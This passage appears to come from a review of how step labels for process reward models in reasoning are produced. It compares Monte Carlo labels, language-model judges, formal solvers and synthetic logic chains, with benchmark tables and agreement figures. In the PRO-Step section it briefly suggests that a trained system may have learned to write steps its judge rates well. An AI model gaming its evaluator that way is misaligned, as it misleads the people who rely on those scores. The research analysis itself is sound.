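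In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs of the same size on labels from different sources. They tested how often each PRM picked a right answer from eight solutions and how well it did on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first wrong step or recognising that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is high only if a PRM does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

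| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, data from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels were best for finding mistakes, despite being the fewest. PRM800K contains different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The two middle rows use the same solutions, so they can be compared fairly. The PRMs differed little in picking answers, and none in the table beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2.

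A PRM that predicts final answers can be good at choosing solutions but bad at finding mistakes. ProcessBench includes 259 solutions to olympiad-level problems that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the wrong step in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0, ahead of 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On the olympiad-level set, it scored 19.8 against 44.3 and recognised only 54% of the correct solutions as correct, compared with 86%. One would expect this if the completer often failed to finish hard problems, so sound steps got bad labels.

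Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on Monte Carlo labels produces a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge the current step. This affects how to combine the step scores. If a solution has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer after each of its ten steps, its overall chance is 80%, but multiplying the scores gives 11%. The last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from people or a model judge.

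These tests show that Monte Carlo labels miss many false steps, but they don't measure how well any PRM detects correct leaps. A PRM could score perfectly on ProcessBench without rejecting the first coin step, because the missing reason doesn't make the solution invalid.

### What effort means for a model judge

A model judge reads the step itself, so it can reject a mistaken step even if later steps repair the error. It can also work in subjects such as law and history, where steps are hard to check formally. *VersaPRM* uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to find the first bad step in each solution. Under its prompt, the judge should be able to verify a good step with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference, and a step that takes "extensive effort" to verify is bad even if it is correct.

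It is unclear what effort means for a language model. It could mean the amount of text the judge writes before reaching a verdict. The judge could write at most 2,048 tokens about a whole solution, or about 340 per step for a six-step solution. But its instructions about effort don't mention this limit. The amount of text also isn't a good measure of step size, because a model that has memorized Fermat's Last Theorem can approve the aliens' line in a few words.

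More plausibly, the judge estimates how much effort a person would need, because it learned the word from human writing. If so, its verdicts are predictions about readers, and one could test them by timing people as they check the same steps. The judge would then be applying something like Berry's suggestion that an adequate argument is one a normal human listener would accept, except that a model predicts the listener's response.

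The judge might reject the first coin step because it gives no reason. But the judge is also given the correct answer and may be able to supply the argument about the tenth toss. If it does so without stating the argument, it will accept the step despite the missing reason. A judge that overestimates how much effort a step needs will make the opposite mistake and reject sound steps that any reader could follow.

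To check the labels, the *VersaPRM* team read three solutions to each of 30 questions, one that the judge had called correct and two that it had called flawed. They agreed with the judge on 83% of the first group and 70% of the second. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. Because they removed both together, the experiment doesn't show how much the definitions helped.

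### Asking the judge sixteen times

Showing the judge the answer can also distort its step labels. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that the judge then tended to mark flawed steps correct when a solution's final answer was right, and sound steps incorrect when it was wrong. They instead withhold the answer, have the model check each solution 16 times, and take a majority vote on each step. They then train the PRM on one check that matches the majority on every step.

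This worked slightly better than giving the judge the answer. The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for a judge that saw the answer and 63.9 for a single check without it. The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels, and they agreed with 89% of the majority votes and 76% of the single checks.

If each check independently had a 76% chance of being right, a majority vote of 16 would be right about 99% of the time. The actual figure is 89%, which suggests that the judge makes the same mistakes repeatedly. Voting removes occasional slips, but it doesn't help if the judge fills in the same missing argument every time.

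There is still a good case for this method, since it needs neither human labels nor known answers. Rahman and colleagues used one of their PRMs as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward was based on whether the final answer was right. The PRM checked every step, but the reward was only its final yes-or-no output on the solution, so the result doesn't show that rewarding individual steps helped.

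### Why two judges disagreed about reasoning

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses a much stricter rule about unsupported claims. Its system answers questions by searching for documents, and another model, QwQ-32B, labels each step good or bad, with bad as the default. QwQ-32B may not rely on its own knowledge and must treat any claim that isn't in the documents as made up. If a model answers "Canberra" from memory when asked for the capital of Australia, the step counts as bad even though the answer is right.

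This rule rejects many correct leaps, but it also rejects some justified steps, such as stating Australia's capital from memory. It still makes sense for oversight, because a reader can't tell from the text whether a model remembered the answer or guessed.

The rule also seems to have improved the system's reasoning. Of its correct answers, 26.8% had a flawed step in the reasoning, compared with 40.3% for a version trained only on outcomes. QwQ-32B produced both the training labels and these measurements, so some of the improvement may come from the system learning to write steps that QwQ-32B rates well.

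To check the labels, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge 500 steps under the same rules. One step produced no valid label.

| Kind of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The two models agreed on 28 of the 50 reasoning steps, and about 25 agreements would be expected by chance. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the inherent subjectivity of judging whether a piece of reasoning provides new and useful information. That is plausible, but the question may also be too vague. Two judges might agree more often about whether a claim follows from the documents than about whether it is useful.

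They also point out that reasoning steps are only a tenth of the audit. The share in their training data is even smaller, at 0.5%, so the disagreement probably does little harm to their system. It would matter much more in mathematics, where nearly every step is reasoning. With only 50 steps, the true rate of agreement could easily be from about 42% to 70%. The researchers also labelled 50 solutions by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps, but that figure covers all kinds of step.

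### Steps that a solver can check

A formal tool can guarantee that a step follows if the step is stated in the tool's language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) presents FoVer, a method that labels steps in language models' answers to formal logic and theorem-proving tasks. The labels come from Z3, a program that decides whether a set of formal statements can all be true together, and from the proof assistant Isabelle. FoVer needs no human annotators or repeated calls to a language model. PRMs trained on its labels also improved on reasoning in ordinary language.

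In general, a solver can test a step by assuming that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose the premises are "A", "if A then B" and "if B then C", and the next step states C. The solver looks for a way to make

$$A\wedge(A\to B)\wedge(B\to C)\wedge\neg C$$

true. There is none, so C follows, even though the step leaves out B. With twenty "if" statements in a row, a step that jumped from the first claim to the last would pass the same test.

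The size of the steps that pass therefore depends on the solver's strength, as with Mizar's checker. A line in an Isabelle proof often names an automatic method for proving it, and a line that fails with a weak method may pass with a stronger one. A solver with a time limit can also run out of time on a sound step. If the label depends only on whether the solver succeeds, a more powerful computer can change the same step's label from bad to good.

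This is the purest form of the reliability account, because the solver checks only whether the conclusion follows. It catches false steps very well, but it accepts any correct step it can verify, however large.

### A skipped fact about a baker

A formal system can be stricter by requiring each step to name its rule and the facts it uses. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, generate correct chains of such steps, introduce an error at a chosen point and work out how the rest of the chain would continue. They then translate the chains into ordinary language. Because they choose where to put each error, they know exactly where it is.

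One chain is about a baker called Monkey Buns. By the fourth step, these facts are available:

- The townsfolk adore him.
- He doesn't want to leave town.
- He isn't cheerful.

Two rules matter here, slightly reworded:

- If the townsfolk adore him, he wants to leave town or makes animal-shaped pastries.
- If exactly one of "he enjoys baking" and "he makes animal-shaped pastries" is true, he is cheerful.

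The correct chain uses the first rule to infer that he makes animal-shaped pastries. Because he isn't cheerful, the second rule implies that he either makes these pastries and enjoys baking or does neither, so the chain concludes that he enjoys baking. The faulty chain uses the second rule to conclude that he enjoys baking without first establishing that he makes the pastries. Both chains reach the same correct conclusion.

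Chi and Wang label the jump as the first error because a prerequisite is missing. A solver with all the facts and rules would accept the jump, since the conclusion follows. The jump also satisfies their general definition of a valid step, which requires only that the conclusion be derivable from what came before. They catch it with a separate check on whether the chain has already established the facts that the step depends on.

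Whether this jump is an error depends on the list of rules. A designer could add a rule that if the townsfolk adore him, he doesn't want to leave town, and he isn't cheerful, then he enjoys baking. The new rule follows from the other two, so it would allow no new conclusions, but it would make the jump a single permitted step. Boghossian's objection to a bare list of permitted rules applies here, because nothing in the system explains why the original two rules belong on the list and the new one doesn't.

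This method also rejects some sound steps. Of the 20,000 faulty chains in the training set, 869 have a missing prerequisite and 1,185 have a valid step that repeats something already established. PRM800K's labellers would have called such a repetition neutral.

Training on these chains helped a small Llama model choose among eight solutions to logic problems, raising its average score from 52.8% to 59.1%. The benefit for mathematics was weaker. The model's ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still low. Real solutions don't come with a complete list of rules, so someone would have to write one before using this check on them.

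*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes a system that builds programs from ten basic operations and checks the output of each. Before checking, a parser divides the input and the answer into objects, and the system can't score two things separately if the parser treats them as one. Some of the checks are also partial, so an output can pass and still be wrong.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

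Researchers often combine methods to reduce noise. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a model judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all the solutions. Gan and colleagues were stricter, keeping a solution only if the two methods agreed on every step.

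Agreement between the methods is useful when they make different mistakes. The judge can reject a false step from which the completer happened to recover, and when the judge wrongly objects to a step, successful continuations can be evidence against the objection. But both methods may accept the first coin step, because the completer can finish the solution from there and the judge can supply the missing argument. Adding a solver wouldn't help, because the claim does follow from the description of the tosses.

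Filtering may also remove the examples a PRM would need to learn about step size. If the judge rejects a correct leap for lacking a justification, the Monte Carlo label will probably still be positive, and the filter will discard the solution because the two labels disagree.
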